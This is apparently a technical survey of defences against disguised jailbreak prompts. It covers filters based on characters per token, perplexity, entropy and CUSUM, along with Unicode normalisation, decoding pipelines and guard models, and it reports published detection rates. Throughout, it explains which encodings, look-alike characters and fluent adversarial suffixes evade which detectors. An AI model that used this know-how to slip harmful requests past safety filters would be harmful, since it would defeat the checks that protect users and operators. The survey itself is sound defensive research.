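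The closest evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text, and it is mixed. Sai Teja trained a detector on altered examples. It withstood superficial changes, but when attacks changed the wording and kept the meaning, it caught only 48.8% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a RoBERTa detector handled paraphrases well but was weak against look-alike letters. One possible reason for its success with paraphrases is that text paraphrased by a language model is still AI-written. Detecting AI writing doesn't help a prompt filter much, because many harmless users also have a chatbot polish their writing.

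### Attackers who know the detector

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Research on images had already shown how misleading such tests can be. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images, taken from seven recent papers. They designed a new attack against each detector, and all ten detectors failed.

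One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attempt succeeded with only about 10% more alteration to the pictures. Keeping the details secret offered little protection, because an attacker who knew how the defender had trained the detector could train a similar one and practise on it. The most effective detector added randomness to the classifier, which forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on small colour photographs, but people still couldn't see them.

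One of the ten was a density detector much like that of Yoo and colleagues. It worked on digits if the attacker didn't know about it, but failed on the colour photographs even then, because the altered image looked more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed marks of an adversarial example often came from the particular attacks that researchers had used. For disguised text, this suggests asking whether a trace comes from the disguise itself or from one attack program. Swapping alphabets necessarily leaves foreign letters in the text, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word. Rare synonyms, however, result partly from using a thesaurus, and they become less common when a language model picks the words.

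They advised testing every detector on more than one dataset, against an attacker who knows how it works, and reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Attackers adapt, so published detection rates can become outdated. A test with ready-made attacks can still estimate how well a detector would do against people who copy old tricks, who may be the majority, but not against anyone who puts in more effort.

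Text gives an attacker less freedom than images do, because any change to a word is perceptible, unlike a slight change in a pixel's brightness. Yoo and colleagues tested attacks that took their density detector into account without full access to it. The detector's AUROC on IMDb fell by three to five percentage points, while the AUROC of detectors based on perplexity and word frequency rose by one to six, because the stronger attacks had to change more words. Attackers with full access could evade the density detector, but their text had worse grammar, higher perplexity and a less faithful meaning. Combining detectors that measure different things therefore seems sensible, although an attack aimed at all of them might find a compromise that evades them all.

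### What a robust detector would imply

Researchers turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying altered inputs correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that the two tasks are closely linked for small changes.

In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the ordinary input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within distance ε. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2.

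Suppose a detector of toxic comments withstands any change of up to four letters, meaning that it either labels the altered comment correctly or rejects it. An attacker changes two letters. If the detector accepts the altered comment, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches the texts that differ from it by at most two letters until it finds one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the original comment is among those texts. The text it finds differs from the original by at most 2 + 2 = 4 letters, so the detector's label for it is correct and the classifier can use that label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

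The search makes the classifier inefficient. A 100-letter comment has about 3.1 million variants with one or two letters replaced, and about 1.7 × 10²⁷ with up to ten replaced.

Tramèr used the theorem as a plausibility check on 14 published image detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For one detector, the implied accuracy under attack was 75%, while the best known classifier reached 30%. Either its designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their tests were too weak. The theorem doesn't establish which explanation is right, and an inefficient classifier might in principle be easier to build than an efficient one. But Tramèr points out that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation alone, and that stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

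The theorem holds for any measure of change that is a metric. The main requirement for a metric is the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two texts can't exceed the distance by way of a third. The number of replaced letters or words is a metric, but Tramèr notes that the usual measure for an adversarial patch, a block of altered pixels in one part of an image, is not. An adversarial suffix resembles a patch because it is one block of added text, so the theorem may not apply to it in any useful way.

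Conspicuous disguises fall outside the theorem for a different reason. Rot13 changes all nine letters of "bake bread", but changing only seven of them can produce "ride bikes". A detector robust to nine changed letters would have to reject "ride bikes" or label it as a text about baking, but it would also have to recognise it as an ordinary text about cycling. No detector can do both, so the robust detector that the theorem assumes cannot exist at this distance.

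A practical detector only has to recognise text that looks like rot13, without working out what the message means. Even when strong encryption makes a message unreadable to any classifier, a simple entropy test can often flag it. Someone attacking a chatbot may accept being conspicuous, because the target model has to understand the prompt but no person has to find it natural. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) criticises research on altered text for confusing security with other aims, such as evaluating models. For security, the results on imperceptible changes apply only to attackers who have a reason to stay close to the original text.

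## Experiments on encoded prompts and altered characters

One test for encoded text takes little computation because it uses the prompt's token count, which every chatbot already has. Encoded text usually breaks into more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter based on this difference and reports near-perfect accuracy. The difference is real, but the harmless prompts used in the paper were probably easier to recognise than those in real traffic.

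### Why unfamiliar text takes more tokens

Many language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. The tokenizer's vocabulary starts with single bytes. A program then finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries. A common word like "bread" is likely to get its own token, but "oernq", the same word in rot13, is so rare that the tokenizer has to assemble it from shorter pieces.

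Harmless texts also differ in how many characters fit into a token. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. With most of them, a token held nearly ten times as many characters in essays or Python code as in emoji. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens depending on the tokenizer, so each tokenizer needs its own threshold.

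### Counting characters per token

The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens, and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts into 128 tokens:

613 / 128 ≈ 4.79 characters per token

They then moved every letter three places along the alphabet, which is known as a Caesar cipher. The passage is still 613 characters long, but the tokenizer now needs 294 tokens:

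613 / 294 ≈ 2.09 characters per token

The threshold for GPT-4o is 2.92, so the filter passes the English and flags the cipher.

For the main experiment, Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each one in five ways: with the Caesar cipher, in Base64, as binary digits, backwards, and in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits that resemble them. They ran the originals and the encoded versions, about 120,000 prompts in total, through four tokenizers.

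| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The accuracy figures make the filter look better than it is, because encoded prompts made up five-sixths of the collection. A filter that flagged every prompt would have been right 83% of the time.

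The paper gives no false positive rates, so those in the last column are estimates based on its other results. Zychlinski and Kainan scored each encoding separately against the same ordinary prompts. For GPT-4o, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. Such different encodings are unlikely to cause the same number of errors, so the errors probably came from the ordinary prompts that all four tests shared. If so, the filter flagged about 0.8% of those prompts. At that rate, a million prompts containing 100 encoded attacks would produce about 8,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of alarms would be real.

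Zychlinski and Kainan say that their filter beats perplexity, which they measured with three small language models. In their plots, the perplexities of ordinary and encoded prompts overlapped, and the two groups separated clearly only after Zychlinski and Kainan added characters per token. They report no detection rates for perplexity, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Some overlap is expected because a model can soon learn that the next character in a string of binary digits is almost always a 0 or a 1.

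Perplexity also did badly in *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which borrowed a perplexity threshold chosen to keep false positives within 1%. The threshold flagged 26.75% of the paper's own 2,000 harmless prompts and 28.67% of its jailbreaks, so flagging barely distinguished attacks from harmless prompts. Only three of the ten kinds of jailbreak used an encoding or a rare language, which partly explains the low detection rate but not the false alarms.

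### Code, keys and other languages

Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This probably made little difference, because a single number chosen on so many prompts can't fit their quirks very closely. The choice of harmless prompts matters more. Well over half came from two collections, one about the video game Dota 2 and one about Science On a Sphere, a museum display that projects data onto a globe. Zychlinski and Kainan don't report how many prompts contained program code, access keys or legitimate encoded data.

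It is unclear whether ordinary code would cause false alarms. *LoPace* (2026) found that prompts with a lot of code usually had 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token. That range includes GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, although the measurement used an older OpenAI tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues found that Python code was about as compact as essays. But their Python came from one popular public library that may well have been in the tokenizers' training text, so a company's private code could score lower.

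Access keys in harmless prompts would almost certainly set off the filter. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of a tool that searches program code for leaked passwords and keys, proposes using the same ratio to find them. Among strings that a first search had picked out, a threshold of 2.5 characters per token caught 98.6% of the real secrets. An entropy threshold caught 70.4% and raised nearly four times as many false alarms.

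The filter also had difficulty telling ordinary Chinese and Arabic from encoded English, because their scores were similar. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) reports that most of the tokenizers it tested need several times more tokens per character for Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is a second tokenizer, from the 2019 model GPT-2, which often splits a Chinese character into several tokens. Each token becomes at least one character when decoded separately. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so decoding them separately produces at least six characters. For English, encoded or not, the decoded total equals the original length. Comparing the two lengths therefore separates ordinary Chinese from encoded English, but Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic.

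They report that the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. At that length, one unusual word could decide the outcome. Roberts and colleagues found that a word picked at random from a large English dictionary takes between two and three tokens on average. A rare seven-letter word split into three tokens has 2.33 characters per token, below all four thresholds.

Short stretches matter because a disguise may fill only part of a prompt. Together, the plain and ciphered versions of the King passage have 1,226 characters and 422 tokens, or 2.91 characters per token, barely under the threshold. With somewhat more English, the message would go undetected. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose scoring a sliding window of a few tokens, and show one example of a five-token window finding the encoded part. They don't report how often such windows flag ordinary prompts. The packed-file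 experiments suggest that this rate could be much higher than for whole prompts.

### Each measurement sees different changes

The Caesar cipher, like rot13, does not change entropy based on letter counts, but it breaks up the familiar sequences for which the tokenizer has long tokens. Encoded text can therefore have normal entropy but a very unusual tokenization.

| Encoding | Letter counts | Entropy from those counts | Characters per token |
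|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | Change | Same | Fewer |
| Reversed text | Same | Same | Fewer |
| Leetspeak | Change | Slightly lower | Fewer |
| Binary digits | Change | Much lower | Fewer |
| Base64 | Change | Usually higher | Fewer |

Reversed text would also pass a byte profile like PAYL's. Encoding a prompt as binary digits lowers its entropy because the text then has only three symbols, including the space, so each carries at most 1.58 bits on average. A rule that looks for high entropy would miss prompts encoded this way.

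*Rare Not Random* notes that the characters-per-token ratio fails on passphrases because they consist of ordinary words. A code that replaces words with other ordinary words would escape detection for the same reason, though a perplexity filter might flag the sentence because it makes no sense. Lyu (2026) found the reverse of the cipher's mismatch in program code, where some secrets have high character entropy but low token entropy.

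Combining measurements should catch more disguises than using any one alone, but each extra measurement also adds false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan tried only fixed, well-known encodings, so we can't tell from their results how well the filter would work against an adaptive attack.

### Combined changes inside a classifier

Altered characters also increase the number of tokens, even when a reader can't see the change. *NormDetect* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, found that documents with look-alike letters averaged 489 tokens before cleaning and 327 afterwards. For documents with zero-width characters, the average fell from 506 to 279. An existing detector caught 75.5% of unedited AI-written documents, but only 4.2% of those with look-alikes and 2.0% of those with zero-width characters. The extra tokens that caused these misses could also have been used to detect the alterations.

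A classifier can learn to recognise such changes, but Mashaido and Das (2026) argue in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* that high accuracy may hide a weakness. They used templates to generate 10,000 examples each of four kinds of prompt. One kind was ordinary, two had an instruction added at the beginning or end, and the fourth had a random mixture of look-alike letters, invisible characters, stray punctuation or emoji, and pieces of instructions. Three small BERT-type classifiers sorted the four kinds with 99.3% to 99.4% accuracy.

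Mashaido and Das then looked at how one classifier, DistilBERT, represents prompts internally as points. On average, ordinary prompts were 1.71 apart, and disguised prompts were 24.34 from ordinary ones. But the closest disguised prompt was only 1.02 from an ordinary one. They call this "latent embedding collapse" and conclude that a larger model doesn't prevent it.

The smallest distance is less reliable than the spread of the distances, because it depends on a single pair of prompts among many thousands. Distances between disguised and ordinary prompts had a standard deviation of 4.51, compared with about 0.2 for the prompts with added instructions. A spread that large would arise if roughly 4% of the disguised prompts lay among the ordinary ones and the rest lay far away. These prompts would make up about 1% of all prompts, close to the 0.7% that DistilBERT misclassified.

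The overlap may therefore consist largely of prompts that the classifier got wrong. Mashaido and Das say that overlap occurs even where predictions are correct, but they don't show how many of the overlapping prompts were errors. They also applied the changes at random, so some "disguised" prompts may have received hardly any. Such prompts would look ordinary and would probably do little to mislead a filter. The experiment is weak evidence that a detector can miss heavily altered text, though it does give a good reason to check a detector's hardest cases separately.

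### How chatbots and guards respond

Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, tested 14 language models between April and June 2025 with 40 prompts that used four kinds of unusual text. They report average success rates of 38% to 52%, depending on the kind of text. These rates overstate the danger because they count unclear and unrelated answers as successes, along with harmful ones. Some small models couldn't decode Base64 and gave irrelevant replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded it and refused, so the ability to read an encoding doesn't by itself make a model unsafe. The models in this test are also old by now.

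Nguyen and colleagues suggest a separate defence for each kind of text, such as decoding Base64 or using character recognition to read words drawn with symbols. They have not yet tested any of these defences.

Guard models seem to react very little to how encoded text looks. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any true cipher. A detector that treated odd text as suspicious would have blocked many more. When the prompts were in full-width letters, a wide form of the Latin alphabet common in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the harmful ones and WildGuard blocked none.

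Zhang and colleagues tested whether a guard fails because it can't decode a message or because it decodes the message and still labels it safe. They trained a simple classifier on each guard's internal activity to tell harmful plain-English prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to the encoded versions. An ordinary significance test suggested that the activity revealed the content of 17 of the 19 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other, but only three and four remained after further checks. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and encoding preserves such differences, so the classifier could succeed by detecting length alone.

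For text with zero-width characters, the guards' activity still revealed harmful content in about 8 and 7 prompts per 100 that they passed as safe. Better training might fix those errors. With true ciphers, Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guards had decoded anything. The models the guards are built on couldn't decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings when asked, so the guards probably couldn't read those either.

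### Restoring altered characters

An operator doesn't have to decide whether altered characters are suspicious if a program can change them back. Unicode's standard normalisation turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it keeps the Cyrillic "а" separate from the Latin "a" because they are different letters. Replacing look-alikes therefore also requires a table that maps each one to the letter it resembles.

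In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a program needed only a table of 47 look-alike character pairs and a rule that deletes zero-width characters to clean altered text. After it removed zero-width characters, 97% of documents were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. The rest differed only because the originals contained other characters that normalisation changes. Cleaning reduced the share of human-written documents with zero-width characters that one detector wrongly identified as AI-written from 98.5% to 1.0%. After the program cleaned text containing look-alikes, detectors recovered between 86% and 104% of their original detection rates.

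Results for safety filters are similar, though on a smaller scale. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that changed 5.5% of its verdicts when look-alike letters replaced ordinary ones. When the text was normalised first, it changed none. For leetspeak, normalisation reduced the share from 7.1% to 2.4%. Digits are harder to convert back than Cyrillic letters because they are common in harmless text, and in some versions of leetspeak a "1" can stand for either "i" or "l". The developers made the substitutions themselves and knew which ones to reverse, so an unfamiliar substitution would probably change more verdicts.

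*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) normalised web pages containing planted instructions and measured less than 0.5% of extra delay. Normalisation helped most against invisible characters. Deleting every zero-width character would damage more than Persian text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) gives the examples of some Indian scripts and emoji made of several joined symbols, and recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use. An operator can log what the program removed, so that normalising doesn't destroy the trace.

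Developers can instead train a guard on altered examples, but the guard may learn to treat the alteration itself as harmful. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard trained this way on Russian wrongly flagged 13.9% of harmless requests that had been altered (500 of 3,599), but only 1.6% of those that had not (69 of 4,234). The guard was also sensitive to small differences between training and test. One disguise imitated typing with the wrong keyboard layout, and the test version treated six letters differently from the training version. An early build missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this disguise. After the developers matched the two versions and rebalanced the training examples, the guard missed 12.5%.

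The two approaches can also interfere with each other. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that normalising incoming text helped a detector of AI-written text, but not when the training data was normalised as well. Cleaning the training data removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

### Decoding before the check

Character normalisation does not change Base64 text, which contains only ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for AI shopping agents. The scanner caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed instructions encoded in Base64. A filter has to decode the text and check the result to catch those instructions.

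Decoding prompts before classifying them can greatly improve detection when the encoding is known. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, tested a small classifier on 100 harmful prompts in Base64. It caught 7% without decoding and all of them with it, and the preprocessing added less than a tenth of a millisecond. The classifier's false positive rate is unclear. The reported precision implies that the best version wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, but the threshold analysis implies that it flagged none.

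The decoder also has to recognise what to decode. Ahmed and colleagues describe a rule that looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which would match the word "bake". Decoded, "bake" becomes the letter "m" and two bytes that aren't readable text. A decoder can discard results that don't make sense.

Yang and colleagues' DecipherGuard does this for three disguises. It first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a program identifies the language, and the system translates the prompt if it is in Zulu. Otherwise it tries every possible Caesar shift and keeps a result that the program recognises as English. Llama Guard then judges the recovered text. Yang and colleagues also trained Llama Guard further on examples of jailbreaks, and the full system blocked far more harmful prompts than Llama Guard did alone:

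| Disguise | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Decoding accounts for much of this gain, but in the test extra training worked nearly as well without it. Across all ten kinds of jailbreak, Llama Guard blocked 57.65% of prompts. Decoding alone raised this to 76.23%, extra training alone to 92.31%, and both together to 94.05%. The training examples were all jailbreaks, so the trained guard may have learned to flag any Base64 text, much as some malware classifiers learned to flag packing. The false positive rate of 1.12% doesn't show whether it did, because all the harmless prompts in the test were in plain English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that the training and test sets contained different disguised versions of the same requests.

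### When the filter can't read what the model can

A list of decoders covers only the encodings on the list. An attacker can apply one encoding on top of another, or explain a new code in the prompt, and a capable model may be able to follow it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* suggests decoding repeatedly until nothing changes, which would handle layers of known encodings, but the scanner's developers have not tested this. Yang and colleagues say their system's performance on unfamiliar disguises is unknown. The theorem by Ball and colleagues implies that some gap of this kind can always remain when a filter is much weaker than the model it protects.

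The operator can narrow the gap by having the target model decode the prompt. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested this with models that read both text and images. The target transcribed any text in an image and restated the request in plain language without answering it, and a guard then checked the restatement. Guards that read only text had blocked none of the harmful requests hidden in images, but they blocked 67% to 90% with this step.

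The increase in false alarms depended heavily on the guard. When given transcriptions of the images, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 9 points more of the harmless ones. WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the harmful requests but also 69 points more of the harmless ones. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that models tend to refuse by mistake, so false alarms would probably be less common on ordinary traffic.

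Restating a request can also remove the words a guard uses to recognise it. Guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language and 43.4% of the same requests written as program code. After the target restated the code as prose, they blocked only 18% to 27%. In a separate measurement on images, a direct transcription kept 79.6% of the important words in the original request, but a restatement kept only 39.6%. A guard should therefore check both the original and the restatement. This catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

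An attacker can also switch disguises. Zhang and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of eleven disguises got it past the defences and produced a harmful answer. Against one target model, 89% of requests succeeded with no guard, 66% with the best guard alone, and 68% with the best combination of guard and decoding. On a second target, adding decoding reduced the lowest success rate from 82% to 70%. Checking both the original and the restatement reduced success rates to between 43% and 69%, but with well-calibrated guards, 83% to 91% of the harmless requests then failed.

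Flagging is most useful for text that remains unreadable after normalisation and decoding. The operator can detect such text by its number of characters per token, without knowing the code, and then ask the user what it is or send it to a more capable guard. Blocking the text would stop some attacks that no decoder on the list can read, but it would also block every access key and harmless file that splits into tokens the same way.

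## Experiments on adversarial suffixes, from unreadable to fluent

An adversarial suffix leaves the harmful request readable, so a filter doesn't need to decode it. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for such suffixes, some of which also worked on commercial chatbots. The early suffixes were gibberish, to which language models assign a very low probability, so perplexity was an obvious way to detect them.

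### Perplexity against the first suffixes

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used this program to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and about 175,000 harmless prompts, two-thirds of them from one collection of instructions. They measured every prompt's perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

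Nearly 90% of the generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except some that still contained the search program's placeholder text, which Alon and Kamfonas disregarded. The human-written jailbreaks had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were very short, such as a single word or a phrase with code, mathematics or a spelling mistake in it. Suffix attacks are longer, because the suffix comes on top of a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They scored it with F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

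F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Detector | F2 | F2 without human-written jailbreaks | Suffix attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | nearly all | about 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 93% | about 0.2% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% | about 0.004% |

The last two columns are estimates for the two thresholds, calculated from the F2 scores on the assumption that no human-written jailbreak crossed either threshold. This is likely, given how ordinary those jailbreaks looked. The classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. Its F2 scores are consistent with one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts.

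Researchers have disagreed about how serious false positives are. Alon and Kamfonas call them a significant challenge for a plain perplexity filter. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, calls such filters appealing because they raise few false alarms. A false positive rate of 0.2% fits both descriptions. The filter would wrongly flag only 2 in every 1,000 harmless prompts, but if 100 prompts in a million were attacks, only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

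The two-feature classifier would do far better if real traffic resembled the test data, but one false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge they would have preferred data covering the full range of real conversations.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) provides some evidence from real conversations, though in its setting the attacker is the one trying to detect suspicious queries. A fingerprint is a secret query that a developer can use to check whether someone else's model is a copy of the developer's own. A person running a stolen copy would want to recognise such queries and refuse to answer them. The experiment compared 128 fingerprints, produced by a search much like the one behind the early suffixes, with real chatbot queries. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly. But fingerprints may be easier to detect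 than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak also includes a readable request, which lowers its average perplexity.

Perplexity's success on gibberish has a theoretical explanation. The best test between two explanations of a text compares the text's probability under each. If one explanation is that someone drew every token at random from the vocabulary, all texts of the same length are equally probable under it. These texts then differ only in their probability under the language model, and ranking them by that probability is the same as ranking them by perplexity. The early suffixes were close enough to random for this to be a useful approximation, but the argument doesn't apply to suffixes that read like English.

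Very short messages are a problem for perplexity filters even without fluent attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so a filter using it would flag the message for one typo.

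### Why longer attacks score lower

Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against prompt length and found that the attacks formed a cluster that a classifier could separate from ordinary prompts. Such a pattern arises partly because perplexity averages over a prompt's tokens, so the same suffix affects it less in a longer prompt.

Suppose that a request averages 5 bits of surprise per token, and that a suffix of 20 tokens averages 14 bits per token.

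| Length of request | Average for the whole prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11 bits | 2,048 |
| 40 tokens | 8 bits | 256 |
| 160 tokens | 6 bits | 64 |

All three rows use the same suffix. The prompt's perplexity is well above a threshold of 1,000 with the shortest request, but lower than that of "This film is good" with the longest.

Averaging alone can produce the sloping band that such prompts form when plotted on logarithmic scales, so the band isn't necessarily evidence about attacks. A classifier that also uses length can partly correct for the averaging, which is probably one reason adding length helped. But the correction depends on the suffix lengths in the training data. Alon and Kamfonas generated all their suffixes with one program at its default settings, so their classifier's excellent results may not carry over to suffixes of other lengths.

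### Scoring stretches and single tokens

A windowed perplexity filter avoids much of the averaging. It cuts the prompt into short stretches, scores each one, and flags the prompt if any score exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas describe a test of such a filter against attacks that were also optimized for low perplexity. The filter blocked 80% of them, a good result against attackers who knew about the defence, but it also rejected about 7% of ordinary instructions.

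A filter can also judge each token separately. Surprising tokens occur in all text, for example in names and at the start of new topics, so flagging each one would raise constant alarms. In an adversarial suffix, however, surprising tokens come one after another. The detector in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference. It labels each token as ordinary or adversarial, taking neighbouring tokens into account so that the adversarial ones form continuous stretches.

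In a simplified version, the detector labels each token ordinary or adversarial and gives the whole labelling a score in bits. A token labelled ordinary adds its surprisal under the language model, and a token labelled adversarial adds 10 bits. Each switch between labels adds another 3 bits. The detector picks the labelling with the lowest total.

If one token in the middle of an ordinary sentence has 12 bits of surprise, labelling it adversarial would lower the total by 2 bits, but the two switches between labels would add 6, so the detector leaves it labelled ordinary. The result is different for a prompt that ends with five tokens of 14, 13, 6, 15 and 14 bits. They total 62 bits as ordinary text but only 53 as adversarial text, 50 for the tokens and 3 for the switch, so the detector marks the whole stretch as adversarial. This includes the 6-bit token, because labelling it ordinary would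 lower the total by 4 bits and add 6 for two more switches.

This detector also shows where the suffix begins and ends, so an operator could remove it and check the rest of the prompt. That would be particularly useful here because the remaining text is a plain English request that a guard model can read.

### The cost of staying within ordinary text

Later search programs were designed to produce readable suffixes, which removed much of the trace that these filters measured. The perplexity filter in *Breaking the Assumptions*, for example, flagged none of the fluent attacks it was tested on. If readable suffixes worked as well as gibberish, attackers would lose nothing by using them.

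To measure what they do lose, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, required different attacks to pass the same filter and compared how often they still succeeded. They built the filter by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. If "bake" occurred a million times and "bread" followed it 20,000 times, "bread" would have a probability of 2% after "bake". They chose counts over a neural language model because a neural model's perplexities are hard to interpret and can't be compared across models. With counts, an operator can look up which pairs caused the filter to reject a prompt.

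The filter's threshold let 99.9% of ordinary text through. That is a realistic setting for a first check.

Boreiko and colleagues then adapted well-known attacks to satisfy the filter. The adapted attacks still worked against recent safety-trained models, but less often than earlier publications had reported. Attacks found by automated search did much better than attacks written by a language model. The effective attacks used many rare word pairs, including some typical of Reddit posts or program code.

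This is the most direct evidence that making an attack look ordinary conflicts with making the target comply. The conflict limits attackers but doesn't stop them, partly because rare pairs are unusual enough to be useful in an attack but common enough in some harmless text to pass the filter. A stricter threshold would block more of these pairs, but also more of the harmless posts and code that contain them.

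Passing this filter is also easier than writing fluent English. A string such as "the end of the same time to be" consists of common word pairs but means nothing. A filter that used more context could reject it, so the experiment may understate how much an attacker loses by making a suffix fully readable. However, the experiment tested only the attacks available at the time, and a better search might lose less.

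### Adding up small rises in uncertainty

A fluent suffix may contain no token surprising enough to stand out but still differ slightly from ordinary text at many tokens in a row. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector that adds up these small differences.

It measures entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, rather than surprise, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually appears. After "peanut butter and", entropy is low because the model gives "jelly" a high probability. If the next word is "gravel", surprise is high even though entropy was low.

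Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropy often rises when a suffix begins and then stays high. They suggest that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from without making the text unreadable.

The detector needs a baseline, which it takes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. It works as follows:

1. It calculates the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, m.
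2. It measures the spread, s, as 1.4826 times the median distance from m. The constant makes s match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.
3. For each token of the user's message, it converts the entropy H into a standard score, Z = (H − m) / s.
4. It updates a running sum, W, which starts at zero and can't go below it.

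The new value of the sum is

W = max(0, W + Z − k)

where the W on the right is the previous value and k is an allowance that the detector subtracts at every token. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, h. The statistician E. S. Page published this method, known as CUSUM, in 1954 for continuous inspection, where a small lasting change matters more than a single odd measurement.

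In this invented message of ten tokens, the suffix starts at the fifth token. The baseline has a median of 2 bits and a spread of 1 bit, k is 0, and h is 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Score Z | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum W | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

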